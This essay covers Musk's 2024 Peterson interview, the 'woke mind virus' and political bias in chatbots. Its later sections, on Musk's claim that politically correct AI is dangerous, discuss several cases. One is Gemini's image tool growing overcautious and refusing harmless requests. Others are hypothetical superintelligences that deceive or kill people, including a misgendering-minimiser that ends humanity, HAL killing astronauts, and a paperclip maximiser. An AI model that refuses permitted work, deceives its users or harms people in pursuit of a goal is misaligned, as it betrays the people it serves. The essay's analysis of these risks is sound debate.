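# Elon Musk's 2024 Interview with Jordan Peterson on AI and the "Woke Mind Virus"

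## The interview and what Musk said about AI

On 22 July 2024 the psychologist and podcaster Jordan Peterson interviewed Elon Musk at Tesla's factory near Austin, Texas. They talked about artificial intelligence, religion, birth rates, Mars, the American presidential election and the gender transition of one of Musk's children. Musk called for "pro-human" AI, meaning AI development that puts the survival and interests of people before those of machines. He also promised to destroy what he calls the "woke mind virus". On other occasions he has linked the two subjects by arguing that politically correct AI could become dangerous. It is unclear from the published accounts whether he linked them in this interview.

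### Musk, Peterson, xAI and Grok

Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He bought the social network Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X a year later. In 2015 he helped found OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, and he left in 2018. In July 2023 he announced his own company, xAI, which he described that week as "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*). Its main product is Grok, a chatbot that people use through X. Turing Post (2024), in an August 2026 update to its profile of xAI, reported that SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and moved its products under the brand SpaceXAI.

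Peterson was a clinical psychologist at the University of Toronto when, in 2016, he objected to Canadian legislation on gender expression and refused to use what the Hoover Institution called "politically correct gender pronouns". Videos of his objections made him famous. He went on to give a lecture series on the Bible and write the bestseller *12 Rules for Life*. By 2024, his podcast appeared on DailyWire+, the streaming service of a conservative American media company.

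Peterson already admired Musk before the interview. When Musk attacked "wokeness" in December 2021, Peterson replied that he was a fan of anyone who could mass-market an electric car and fire one into space, according to The Daily Wire's *Jordan Peterson Wishes ‘Merry Christmas’ To Elon Musk*.

### The "woke mind virus" before July 2024

The blog post *The woke mind virus* explains that "woke" first meant alert to racial subjugation and now mostly means aware of unequal power between racial groups. Musk uses the word as a condemnation. In December 2021 he told the Babylon Bee, a conservative satirical website, that wokeness is "divisive, exclusionary, and hateful" and that it gives mean people "a shield to be mean and cruel, armored in false virtue". According to press accounts, he also said in that interview that wokeness was among the biggest threats to modern civilization. *Woke mind virus*,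 a page on Musk Wiki, an unofficial collection of Musk's ideas, credits the interview with popularizing "mind virus".

At that point Musk complained mostly about comedy, saying that wokeness wanted to make it illegal and citing the campaign against the comedian Dave Chappelle. A year later, after an audience at a Chappelle show booed him, Musk posted that the virus had to be defeated or nothing else mattered. The blog post responded to this that "it's not a 'mind virus', it's a civil rights movement". In 2023 Musk came closer to defining the virus, saying that it consists of creating "very, very divisive identity politics", as quoted in AM 920 The Answer's *Musk issues woke AI warning*.

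The phrase "woke mind virus" covers progressive ideas about identity, race and gender, though its exact meaning varies from one occasion to the next. The metaphor matters more than the exact meaning because it implies that people catch these ideas without being persuaded, so the ideas need to be stopped rather than answered. It also transfers easily to AI, since a language model absorbs text in bulk without choosing it. The New Statesman (2026) turned the metaphor against Musk. In its account, he laid off nearly 80 per cent of Twitter's staff, pushed the platform's content to the right and released a virus of his own, "the anti-woke mind virus".

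### How a chatbot gets its leanings

A chatbot's political lean, meaning a measurable tendency to favour one side, can come from several sources. The first is pretraining, in which the developer trains a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers to predict the next fragment of text across a large share of the public internet, along with books and articles. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the numbers to give the fragments that actually came next a higher probability. If most texts about a tax or a religion frame it in one way, the model becomes more likely to continue in that frame, even if nobody deliberately inserts an opinion.

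The next step is fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on sample answers, or has people rate its answers and makes the kind they prefer more likely. The results depend heavily on who the raters are and what instructions they are given. The Decoder reported that OpenAI told its reviewers not to favour any political group and called biases "bugs, not features". Fine-tuning can still introduce a political lean because, for example, if there is a rule against hateful answers, someone has to decide what is hateful.

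The system prompt, by contrast, is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's message, usually hidden from the user. It doesn't change the numbers inside the model. An operator can rewrite it in minutes, whereas a new round of pretraining can take months and many chips.

People who complain about "woke AI" often disagree about its cause, and the remedy depends on the cause. While Grok was still in beta, Peterson wrote on X that it was "almost as woke" as ChatGPT. He blamed the "modern corpus of academic text" and called today's language models "irrevocably corrupt", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's anti-woke chatbot "Grok" is too woke for its audience*. Musk blamed the internet but promised that Grok would improve. If they were right that the training text is to blame, every company that trains on the web has the same problem, including xAI.

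In February 2024 Google's Gemini drew racially diverse pictures of America's Founding Fathers and of German Nazis. The talk-show host Dave Rubin blamed "woke programmers", which would mean that a company with different staff could avoid the problem. Musk and Peterson disagreed publicly about the same episode, as TheBlaze reported in *Elon Musk & Jordan Peterson spar over Google’s AI disaster* (2024). They were therefore already discussing political bias in AI five months before their interview in Texas.

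### Setting, length and audience

The interview was streamed live on DailyWire+ and X at 3 p.m. Eastern time from Tesla's Gigafactory Texas. Nine days earlier, on 13 July, a gunman had shot at Donald Trump during a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, and Musk had posted his full endorsement of Trump the same day (Fortune, 2024). Musk had also just announced that X and SpaceX would leave California for Texas in protest at a state law on schools and transgender pupils.

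The Daily Wire's preview of the event, *Elon Musk To Sit Down For Exclusive Interview*, said Musk would give $45 million a month to America PAC, a committee supporting Trump. Musk denied this on air. Deciphr AI's *Elon Musk STUNS Jordan Peterson*, a set of machine-made notes on a clip of the conversation, quotes him as saying, "I'm not donating $45 million a month to Trump." He said he had created the committee to promote meritocracy and freedom from government intervention.

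Published figures for the interview's length differ widely. Know Your Meme's *Jordan Peterson and Elon Musk Interview* (2024) calls it a 45-minute conversation in one paragraph and lists the livestream as 2 hours and 14 minutes long in another. The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk reveals he's a 'Cultural Christian' in conversation with Jordan Peterson* (2024) gives two hours. A screenshot of the X player shows 1:54:59.

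The shortest figure is almost certainly wrong for the whole interview. Peterson's *The Foundation Of Elon Musk’s Philosophy*, a transcript excerpt on the meaning of life and the roots of Musk's curiosity, gives its starting point as 38 minutes and 37 seconds. The shortest figure would leave about six minutes for this passage and everything after it. A length of about two hours fits best, but the exact length is unsettled. The longer livestream may include waiting time at either end, though that is a guess.

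The Express Tribune reported over 18 million views on X within hours, and Know Your Meme reported over 36.9 million in two days, "according to the platform's measurements". Neither number measures how many people watched the whole conversation. X counts a view of a post whenever the post appears in front of a logged-in user, even if that user plays nothing, and it can count the same person more than once. It counts a view of an ordinary video after about two seconds of play with half the picture on screen.

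In one screenshot, Musk's post promoting the interview showed 30.4 million views, while the video player embedded in it showed 5.6 million. Most of those 5.6 million views may have come from people who watched only for a moment. The interview clearly reached a large audience, but these counts don't show how many people watched it attentively.

### Memphis, the name Grok and the universe

Musk began by saying he had been up until five that morning overseeing the start of xAI's new computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, according to the Slovenian magazine City Magazine. In a post the same day, he wrote that training had started at about 4:20 a.m. and called the installation "the most powerful AI training cluster in the world". He wrote in the post, which the Christian news site Faithwire reprinted, that the cluster had 100,000 liquid-cooled H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, on a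 single network that lets the machines read one another's memory directly.

City Magazine wrote that xAI had set up the centre in 19 days, which overstates the speed. Coconote's *Exploring AI, Consciousness, and Society* (2024), a page of machine-made notes that names no speakers but closely matches this interview, gives 19 days as the time from installation to the start of training. Nvidia later gave the same figure, counted from the arrival of the first rack of equipment, and said building the facility took 122 days.

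Speed was the main aim. Talks with the software company Oracle over a possible $10 billion server deal had ended about two weeks earlier, and Musk explained on X that xAI's "fundamental competitiveness depends on being faster than any other AI company" and that this was the only way to catch up. His comment implies that xAI was behind, a more modest position than the talk of the world's most powerful cluster might suggest.

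He then explained that the name "Grok" comes from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where it means to understand something deeply. xAI's stated aim is to understand the universe. Musk traced this aim to the age of 11 or 12, when he told Peterson he had "somewhat of an existential crisis" and read religious texts and then philosophy without finding a satisfying answer. Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* persuaded him that people do not yet know which questions to ask. Chamberlain quotes him on this in *Elon Musk Says He Identifies as a ‘Cultural Christian’* and reports that he subscribes to a "religion of curiosity". On this view, a machine that helps people find better questions is worth building for its own sake.

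Peter Biles doubted that such a machine could exist. In *Musk Wants to Use AI to Understand the Universe* (Mind Matters, 2024), he argued that there is "a categorical difference between computation and comprehension", so only humans will make sense of what the algorithms produce. This objection to the idea of machine understanding has little force against the practical version of Musk's aim, because a system could produce correct new physics without comprehending it.

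If Coconote's notes are accurate, the same part of the conversation touched on the alignment problem, or how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. The notes list "education" as a proposed solution but do not identify who proposed it. They also mention plans for Grok to handle images, video and audio, and the idea that an AI might learn about behaviour from the data that Tesla's cars collect.

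### Larry Page, OpenAI and "team human"

The most quoted passage about AI was Musk's story about his lost friendship with Larry Page, a co-founder and former chief executive of Google. Page had been one of his best friends, and Musk used to stay at his house when he was in the San Francisco Bay Area. They argued there about AI safety, and at one point Page called Musk a "speciesist". Musk came to think that Page was not worried enough, according to Benzinga.

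Philosophers use "speciesist" for someone who gives a being's interests less weight merely because of its species, and they normally use it as a criticism on behalf of animals. According to Musk, Page extended it to machines. Musk accepted the label: "I'm a speciesist in favor of humans instead of machines." He then said Page believed, "if I'm not misspeaking", that people will eventually transfer their minds into computers and "everyone will just be robots". Peterson replied that this was not much different from the death of humanity.

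Musk and Peterson assumed without argument that a person is a living body, and that an uploaded humanity would therefore have died and left copies. Someone who believes that a person is a pattern of memory and thought, which a computer could carry on, would say that humanity had survived.

The account of Page also comes entirely from Musk. He had already told the story to Tucker Carlson on Fox News in April 2023, when he also accused Google of wanting to build a kind of "digital god". The spiked article *Like Elon Musk, I’m a speciesist and proud of it* (2023) reported this approvingly. Musk's retellings add no independent evidence about what Page believes, though they don't make the story false.

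Musk's account of Page led to OpenAI. "It's a crazy thing to not be pro-human," he said, and asked, "If humans are not going to be on team human, who is?" He called this "the final straw" and said it convinced him that a new AI company was needed as a counterbalance to Google. The context suggests he meant OpenAI, though the quotation alone could be read as referring to xAI. Musk said he had wanted OpenAI to be the opposite of Google, a non-profit that would publish its work openly. Movieguide's *Elon Musk Favors Humans Over Machines, and That’s Good News* quotes his claim that he was one of OpenAI's principal co-founders and named it, but wrongly describes Page as his partner in the venture, when OpenAI was meant to counterbalance Page.

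Musk complained that OpenAI had since become a profit-seeking business, and he said he was considering legal action. He had already sued the company in February 2024 and dropped the case in June, and he filed a new one two weeks after the interview. OpenAI, whose side the interview did not include, gives a different account of his departure. In March 2024 it published old emails and said that Musk himself had wanted either a for-profit arm, with majority ownership and control for himself, or a merger with Tesla. In the interview he also presented xAI as continuing OpenAI's founding principles, although xAI was a for-profit company from the start.

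The counterbalance argument has another problem. Musk reasoned that one careless company should not control the most powerful AI, so a more careful rival ought to exist. He acted on this twice, and each new rival gave the others another reason to hurry. Coconote's notes list "digital superintelligence that outstrips human capabilities" as the long-term goal. Even if superintelligence is coming anyway and had better come from people on "team human", the argument depends on xAI being safer than its competitors. The published quotations contain nothing about how it would be safer, beyond its owner's good intentions.

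### The forecasts

Musk also gave a timetable, which the Daily Wire advertised in the headline of *Elon Musk Tells Jordan Peterson That AI Must Be Based On ‘Pro-Human’*. Grok 1.5 was then in use. He said Grok 2 was finishing its training and would arrive in August, roughly as good as OpenAI's GPT-4. Grok 3 would follow in December and would be the most powerful AI in the world. *Elon Musk Talks About AI, Reveals Experience With Son-Turned-Daughter in Interview* (Resurreccion, 2024) reported the last claim as a hope and Coconote reported it as an expectation, so it is unclear how firmly he put it.

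xAI released Grok 2 in August 2024, as Musk had predicted. Grok 3, which was supposed to be the world's leading model by the end of 2024, came out about two months late, in February 2025. That is a small miss by the standards of Musk's forecasts. Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that xAI kept up the pace afterwards, reaching Grok 4 by July 2025.

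### The "woke mind virus" passage

Musk used the phrase "woke mind virus" when the conversation turned to medical treatment for transgender minors. He said that during the Covid pandemic others had "tricked" him into signing consent documents for one of his children and had warned of suicide if he refused. The child is his daughter, Vivian Jenna Wilson, who publicly disputed his account within days. Musk referred to her as a son who was "dead, killed by the woke mind virus". He then vowed to destroy the "virus" and agreed with Peterson that those responsible for such treatment should go to prison.

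Know Your Meme took this to mean that Musk began the whole campaign because he had "lost his son". The dates are consistent with this, since the pandemic began before the Babylon Bee interview of December 2021. But his examples in that interview concerned comedians, and in 2023 he defined the virus by identity politics in general. The family story may well have been his private motive all along, or it may have become his main reason later. His public statements before July 2024 do not show which is true.

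None of the press reports discussed above quotes Musk connecting the phrase with the training of language models. The Express Tribune and Resurreccion treat AI and Musk's daughter's transition as separate topics, and Deciphr AI's notes on the clip containing the "virus" passage cover topics from campaign finance to puberty blockers but do not mention AI. The closest match is a line in Coconote's notes, under the ethics of AI, about "concerns about ideological biases in AI outputs", which has no named speaker or time-stamp. Peterson had been making that complaint in public for months, so the remark could easily be his.

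Musk may have made the connection elsewhere in the two-hour interview, since the press quoted only a few minutes of it. Only the recording or a full transcript could settle this. Until one is checked, his warnings that a "woke" AI might harm people can be attributed only to the other occasions when he gave them.

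## How people reacted to the interview

General news outlets wrote mostly about Musk's daughter. Quartz titled its report *Elon Musk says his transgender child was figuratively 'killed'*, and Salon (2024) and USA Today opened theirs with her. The next day, the blogger Werdmuller (2024) quoted USA Today's opening in *Elon Musk says 'woke mind virus' 'killed' estranged trans daughter*. Werdmuller thought that Musk had misread his own grief, which came from his daughter no longer speaking to him, and that interviews like this one showed why she didn't.

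Reactions on social media followed the same pattern. According to Know Your Meme, a clip of Musk talking about his daughter, posted by the conservative commentator Liz Wheeler, drew over 62,000 likes in two days. Peterson's post of the livestream drew 56,000, and the most popular joke clip drew 21,000. None of the clips on the page is about AI, but a meme site would probably miss a serious discussion of AI safety even if many people had shared one.

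These examples are only some of the coverage, and the later stories focused on Musk's daughter because they were about her reply. Other headlines were about religion, because Musk had called himself a "cultural Christian".

Fewer outlets covered the AI passages, and most of those were conservative, Christian or technology outlets. The Daily Wire, which had hosted the interview, ran a separate story on them. *Musk has high expectations about Grok 3* (Çıtak, 2024), on the technology site Dataconomy, highlighted Musk's promise of the "most powerful AI by every metric" by December. One exception was City Magazine, a lifestyle title that gave most of its space to xAI, OpenAI and Mars, and mentioned Musk's daughter only as a child who had gone through "a difficult period of identity crisis".

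Most of these reports repeated what Musk said without checking it. Benzinga added that Musk advised Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, against a deal with Google in 2014, and that he said in November 2023 he would like to be friends with Page again. But it also traced Musk and Page's rift to 2013 and attributed it to "their differing views on OpenAI", which did not exist until 2015. The article carries a notice that AI tools helped to produce it.

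### Vivian Wilson's reply

Wilson responded on 25 July in an interview with NBC News, her first with any news outlet. "He was not by any means tricked," she said of her father. She said he had read the medical documents at least twice and "knew the full side effects". Both agree that he consented, but they disagree about what he knew at the time. Royle (2024) quotes her at length in *Elon Musk’s transgender daughter accuses ‘narcissistic’ entrepreneur of lying about her childhood*. She also said he had been present for perhaps 10 per cent of her childhood and had shouted at her because her voice was too high. Marcus (2024), in *Elon Musk’s trans daughter accuses billionaire of lying about her medical care*, reports that she defended the treatment, saying it had allowed her to thrive. The Washington Times quoted her as saying that she was 20 and "not a child".

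Musk had also told Peterson that puberty blockers "are actually just sterilization drugs", which goes well beyond the evidence. Doctors have long regarded the effect of blockers on fertility as reversible, according to *Pubertal Suppression for Transgender Youth*, although *Puberty blockers* (Abels, 2023) notes that they could limit fertility when patients also take sex hormones. The *European Academy of Paediatrics statement on the clinical management of children* warns that delaying puberty may affect later fertility. *Use of gonadotropin-releasing hormone agonists in transgender and gender diverse youth* (Tornese, Di Mase and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 51 studies and found no moderate- or high-quality evidence on this question.

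### What supporters praised

Megyn Kelly, a former Fox News presenter with her own show, discussed the interview on 24 July with Michael Knowles, Peterson's colleague at The Daily Wire. Her website's summary, *Elon Musk ‘Vowed to Destroy the Woke Mind Virus’*, called it "emotional" and was favorable to Musk throughout. Knowles argued that a politics built on individual autonomy ends with people claiming to be whatever they like, regardless of their biology. He expected Musk's story to make other former liberals reconsider. Kelly compared the medical treatment of transgender minors to the lobotomy that Rosemary Kennedy, President Kennedy's sister, underwent in 1941.

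Knowles also said that the phrase "woke mind virus" comes from Gad Saad, a Canadian marketing professor whose 2020 book *The Parasitic Mind* treats bad ideas as parasites. Musk's Babylon Bee interview may still have made the phrase popular.

Sara Gonzales, a presenter at Blaze Media, another conservative company, admired Musk's openness and resolve. She called the conversation "a powerful exchange" and compared his vow to destroy the virus to something a superhero would say, according to the company's *Elon Musk’s vulnerable moment with Jordan Peterson over his 'dead' son*. One of her guests then attributed most transgender identification among pupils to a desire for attention after a divorce, based on a remark by an unnamed school principal from the Dallas area.

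Neither Kelly's summary nor the Blaze article mentions AI. These supporters, much like the newspapers that criticized Musk, treated the "woke mind virus" as an issue of families, schools and medicine.

The two Christian outlets focused on Musk's comments about AI. Faithwire reported that he was alarmed by the lack of "pro-human" principles in AI development and quoted him at length, but offered little opinion of its own. Movieguide, which reviews films for Christian families, was more approving. Its headline called Musk's preference for humans over machines "Good News", and the article linked it to his earlier worry that life might lose its meaning once computers and robots can do everything better than people. The article also repeated his older call for government regulation of AI safety, which compared AI to aircraft, cars and medicine. The published quotations from the Texas interview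 contain no proposal that concrete.

A Christian reader would understandably welcome a technologist who sides with people, but Musk's reason for doing so is not religious. In the quotations he favours humans because he is one, and asks who else will be on "team human". A Christian would more likely say that human beings have a special worth that a machine could never acquire, however capable. Both views favour people over today's software. They could lead to different conclusions about a conscious machine, because loyalty to one's own side leaves open whether such a machine could ever join it.

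### Peterson as an interviewer

The harshest review of the conversation came from James Innes-Smith, a former admirer of Peterson. He had once interviewed Peterson for The Spectator, a British conservative magazine, and found his answers thoughtful. In *The descent of Jordan Peterson*, Innes-Smith complained that Peterson now lectures his guests and "drowns out anything interesting the billionaire might have to say". He thought Musk spoke movingly about his child and that Peterson should have let him talk instead of repeatedly interrupting with words like "pathetic".

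In the longer version in The Spectator Australia, he added that the two men "waffle on about the future of AI" and that he had heard much of it before. The story about Larry Page, at least, was not new. But he admitted that he got bored and gave up after 40 minutes, about a third of the way through, so his verdict on the whole interview deserves some caution.

Other people also complained that Peterson gave Musk too little room. Chris Kavanagh wrote on X that Peterson's technique "actually makes me feel some sympathy for Elon". Kavanagh is a psychologist at Rikkyo University in Japan and co-hosts *Decoding the Gurus*, a podcast that, according to Clearer Thinking, examines the techniques of modern online gurus. His post got only about 400 likes, but Know Your Meme found many commenters with the same complaint.

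Jokes about the interview spread more widely than criticism of it. In the most popular one, Peterson describes medieval Christian imagery at length and Musk answers, "Yeah." In another, Musk mentions that he hurt himself fighting a sumo wrestler, and Peterson advises him to eat nothing but beef. A menswear writer's thread about Peterson's clothes got over 11,000 likes in a day. Birdwatch Archive (2024) preserves a fact-checking note on the "sterilization" claim that an X user drafted within eleven hours of the start of the stream. It is unclear whether X ever displayed the note.

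On AI, Peterson seems to have made the opposite mistake and let Musk's claims go unchallenged. City Magazine reports that Peterson asked how Musk came to found OpenAI, and later moved on to the subject of Mars. When Musk described Page's vision of uploaded minds, Peterson condemned it at once, and no published account mentions him asking how Page would have described it.

He also doesn't seem to have asked what "pro-human" would mean when training a model. People's interests conflict, and Musk and his daughter disagree about what was good for her as a teenager. A developer who promises to put humans first still has to decide whose wishes prevail when people disagree, and who makes that decision.

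Peterson could also have asked more practical questions, such as what test result would make Musk delay Grok 3, or why xAI's investors would put less pressure on him than OpenAI's investors had put on OpenAI. Peterson had complained publicly about Grok's politics and could have asked what xAI had done about them. The full recording may contain some of these questions, but the reporters who covered the AI passages did not quote any answers to them.

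### Can a machine understand the universe?

No AI researcher is known to have responded to the interview, but the researcher Sasha Luccioni objected to an earlier proposal by Musk. After the launch of xAI in 2023, Musk said he wanted to make AI "maximally curious". Chinook Observer's *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence* quotes Luccioni as saying that models "can't be curious because they're not sentient".

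Peter Biles, a fiction writer and an editor at Mind Matters, raised a similar doubt about understanding. His is the only response found so far that makes an argument about the AI passages. Mind Matters is published by the Walter Bradley Center, which defends what it calls "human exceptionalism". Biles bases his doubt on a distinction between computation and comprehension, though he allows that the answer "probably depends on what one means by 'understand'".

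Biles asserts this difference without arguing for it. The best-known argument comes from the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined a man locked in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes, copies out the characters the rules prescribe and passes back answers good enough to convince a native speaker, all without understanding any Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does the same thing, so running a program can never be enough for understanding.

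The usual reply to Searle is that the man is only part of a system that includes the rulebook and his notes, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as a person understands English though no single brain cell does. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and work entirely in his head, yet still not know what the characters mean. Whether this settles the matter depends on whether one trusts the man's own report, since his brain would be running a process that answers questions in Chinese, and he might have no more insight into it than into his digestion.

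Musk's project can go ahead without an answer to that question. By Biles's own description, Musk wants a system that can *help us* understand the universe, and a system can help without comprehending anything, as a telescope does. If a machine found new physics and answered physicists' questions until they could use the new physics themselves, the physicists would understand something new about the universe. This is the best reply to Biles, and it holds even if he is completely right about computation.

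It works less well if the machine's results are too complicated for anyone to follow. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a mild case. Biologists rely on its predictions, but these don't come with a simple explanation of why a protein folds as it does. A future system might predict the behaviour of matter perfectly using a theory that no physicist could grasp. If Biles is right that only humans comprehend, then nobody would understand the universe, and xAI would have produced excellent science but missed its stated aim. If he is wrong, the machine might understand the universe while people did not, even though the project is meant to keep humans in first place.

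Biles also mistook Musk's dislike of mind uploading for a sign that Musk has "convictions" about AI's limits. Musk objected to Page's vision of the future because he found it undesirable. He gave no sign of thinking it impossible, and he fears powerful AI because he expects it to work.

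## Musk's argument that politically correct AI is dangerous

Musk had publicly argued for more than a year before the Texas interview that politically correct AI could become dangerous, and he continued to afterwards. At first he mostly complained about bias and promised an alternative, and later he described how bias might get people killed.

### From TruthGPT to Joe Rogan

On 17 April 2023 Musk told Tucker Carlson on Fox News that he would build "TruthGPT", a "maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe". He worried that ChatGPT "is being trained to be politically correct", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). He also said an AI that wants to understand humanity is less likely to destroy it.

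He expanded on that last point when he launched xAI in July 2023. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes his explanation. Musk expected a "maximally curious" AI to favour people because humanity "is just much more interesting than not", much as Earth is "vastly more interesting than Mars". He preferred this to programming morality into a machine, because then "you have to ask whose morality".

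Musk also feared that a morality programmed into an AI could reverse itself. People call this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous double in Nintendo's Mario games. The idea is that a model trained to be good has to represent what bad behaviour looks like, so a small change might make it do the opposite of what its makers intended.

In May 2024, two months before the Peterson interview, Musk complained at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, that AI companies were training their systems to pander to political correctness. He said it was dangerous to teach a superintelligence to deceive. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the future of AI would be either "super awesome or super bad", with a 20 per cent chance of annihilation. Sportskeeda quoted him as saying that one of the bad outcomes was a "super oppressive woke nanny AI" that "just executes you if you misgender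 someone".

Musk returned to Rogan's show in October 2025 and tied the "woke mind virus" to AI. He argued that if developers build it into a powerful system, the system might treat misgendering as the worst possible outcome, and could then eliminate all humans so that nobody could be misgendered.

Put together, these statements make an argument with four steps:

1. Developers train models to give approved answers, which are not always the correct ones.
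2. Some approved answers are false, and others put one value ahead of everything else. A model trained on them learns to deceive, or learns that ranking.
3. A far more capable system would act on what it had learned.
4. A truth-seeking and curious system would avoid these faults and would want humanity to continue.

Musk switches between two different dangers, deception and a warped ranking of values, but an AI system could have either without the other. His favourite example, the misgendering question, is about the ranking of values.

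### What Gemini actually answered

In February 2024 an X user called The Rabbit Hole asked Google's Gemini whether one should misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender woman, to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The New American's *Google AI*, a hostile article in a right-wing magazine, reprints the whole answer, which begins, "No, one should not misgender Caitlyn Jenner to prevent a nuclear apocalypse."

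The rest of the answer undercuts that opening. It calls the question "complex", describes misgendering as hurtful and nuclear war as a cause of "immense suffering", and says it is "understandable" that some people might feel misgendering would be justified. It then calls the decision "a personal one" with "no right or wrong answer" and ends with advice to donate to groups that work against nuclear proliferation.

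Gemini's reprinted answer is bad, but it doesn't rank misgendering as worse than nuclear war. That comparison comes from retellings, including Musk's own. The BBC's *Why Google's 'woke' AI problem won't be an easy fix* reported that Gemini said misgendering would "never" be acceptable, but the word "never" isn't in the reprinted text. Chatbots often give different answers to the same question, so both versions may be genuine.

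The same BBC article reports that Gemini also answered that there was "no right or wrong answer" when a user asked whether Musk's memes were worse than Hitler killing millions of people. In *The Gemini Incident Continues* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether it was right or wrong to tell the truth, and Gemini similarly replied that the question was complex. Google seems to have trained Gemini to hedge on anything that looked like a moral judgement. The ending of the Jenner answer fits that habit better than a fixed belief that misgendering outweighs millions of deaths, though the flat "No" at the start remains unexplained.

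Jenner herself responded to the question by posting "Yes". Musk called the answer "staggering" and wrote that "AI mirrors the mistakes of its creators," as quoted in The Week's *Elon Musk slams Google over Gemini AI's answer on misgendering Caitlyn Jenner* (2024). He thought being "maximally truth-seeking" was the only approach to safety that would work.

Daily Dot (2024) reported that the security expert Robert Graham asked Musk's own chatbot, Grok, the question and got a firmer refusal than Gemini's: it is "never acceptable to intentionally misgender someone". xAI had set out to build an anti-woke chatbot, so its creators' opinions can hardly explain the answer. Training text that Grok shares with Gemini is a more likely cause.

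### Google's explanation, and Peterson's doubts

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan described two faults in the company's image generator. Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time, the model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Google stopped the tool from generating images of people while it worked on a fix.

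Google was less forthcoming about the text answers. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, told staff on 27 February that some "text and image responses" had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable". Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024) published his full memo, which does not explain any particular answer. Senator Lummis's office complained in a letter that Google had not publicly acknowledged the text problem.

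Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti, thought the episode was a technical error in fine-tuning and that nobody at Google had wanted a female Pope. Mowshowitz was less forgiving, and argued that the result is easy to predict if a company adds a demand for diversity to every request regardless of context. He guessed that Google had failed partly to notice what its system was doing and partly to foresee how people would react.

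Musk and Peterson disagreed about whether Google could fix the problem. Musk posted about the scandal on 23 February, and Peterson quickly objected. Judging from TheBlaze's account of Dave Rubin's comments on the exchange, Peterson argued that it was futile to ask the people who had caused the problem to fix it.

Two days later, Musk wrote that a Google executive had called him again and now expected the fix to take months. Musk doubted that Google's "woke bureaucratic blob" would allow it, and said that unless those responsible left, the bias would only become "less obvious and more pernicious". That prediction is very hard to test, because Gemini's answers would count as evidence of bias whether they improved or got worse.

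### From a bad answer to human extinction

Musk's inference from Gemini's bad answer to the end of humanity also assumes that the system would treat misgendering as a quantity to reduce, everywhere and by anyone. If the system cares about nothing else, Musk's conclusion follows, because there would be no misgendering with no people left, and no plan that leaves people talking to one another could guarantee that.

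However, the assumptions are strong. Suppose the system also cares about deaths and counts each one as equal to *w* misgenderings. If P people would otherwise commit N misgenderings in total, killing everyone is the better plan only if *w* × P is smaller than N, so *w* must be smaller than N/P, the average number of misgenderings per person. If that average is 0.1, the system would have to consider a death less than a tenth as bad as a misgendering, and even a system that considered the two equally bad would not kill everyone.

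Gemini's "No" also suggests a different fault from the one Musk describes. It stated a rule that one should not do a certain thing, even to prevent a catastrophe. Someone who refuses to lie even to save a life has an extreme view, but that person is not tempted to kill other people to stop them lying. A machine with such a rule would be dangerous because it would stand by during a missile attack, which would be a serious fault in a system guarding anything important.

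Still, nobody can rule out that a model would learn the goal when its developers meant to teach the rule. Alexander explains that reinforcement learning rewards some behaviours and punishes others, and that many motives can produce the same rewarded behaviour during training. A model that never misgenders anyone might be following a rule, pleasing its raters or trying to minimise misgendering in the world, and the developer sees the same polite text in each case.

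### Where Musk has a point

Musk's third step rests on a standard worry in AI safety. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known example, a powerful system told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people, because nobody told it what else mattered. Musk applies the same reasoning to an AI told to use the right pronouns.

People who reject Musk's solution often accept part of his complaint. Alexander agrees that it feels "creepy" to program one culture's morality into AI, and he worries that locking in today's values could stop moral progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, write that "the problem that distresses Elon Musk is real" in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think companies' efforts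 to avoid offending users produce "mealy-mouthed" AIs and may bias some answers.

Mowshowitz cites a thread about the Gemini episode by Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit. Wong assumed that Google did not mean to put a diverse cast in Nazi uniforms. He reasoned that one of the world's richest technology companies therefore could not get its own product to do what it wanted, which is more worrying than a political agenda would be. I find this the most persuasive reading of the episode, and it doesn't depend on wokeness, since a company with the opposite politics, or none, could make the same kind of mistake.

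The claim about deception also has some support. Mowshowitz discusses a reported hidden instruction that rewrote users' image requests before Gemini handled them. If the report is right, the system misled users about what it was doing and misled the model about what users had asked for. He thought this taught Gemini to be deceptive. But he agreed with Yudkowsky that a dangerously capable AI would figure out how to deceive anyway, so honest training would remove only one source of deception.

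Musk likes to illustrate this point with *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the ship's computer, HAL, kills astronauts. As he tells it, HAL had orders to take the crew to the monolith without letting them know about it, so it decided to deliver them dead. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Mowshowitz objects that the story is about a machine that does what people asked for instead of what they wanted, and that Musk has turned it into a lesson about lying. Musk's reading seems fairer than that to me. The order to keep a secret made the crew an obstacle, so honesty would have saved them in this case, though it would not save anyone from a machine that kills people to make more paperclips.

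### Would a truth-seeking AI be safer?

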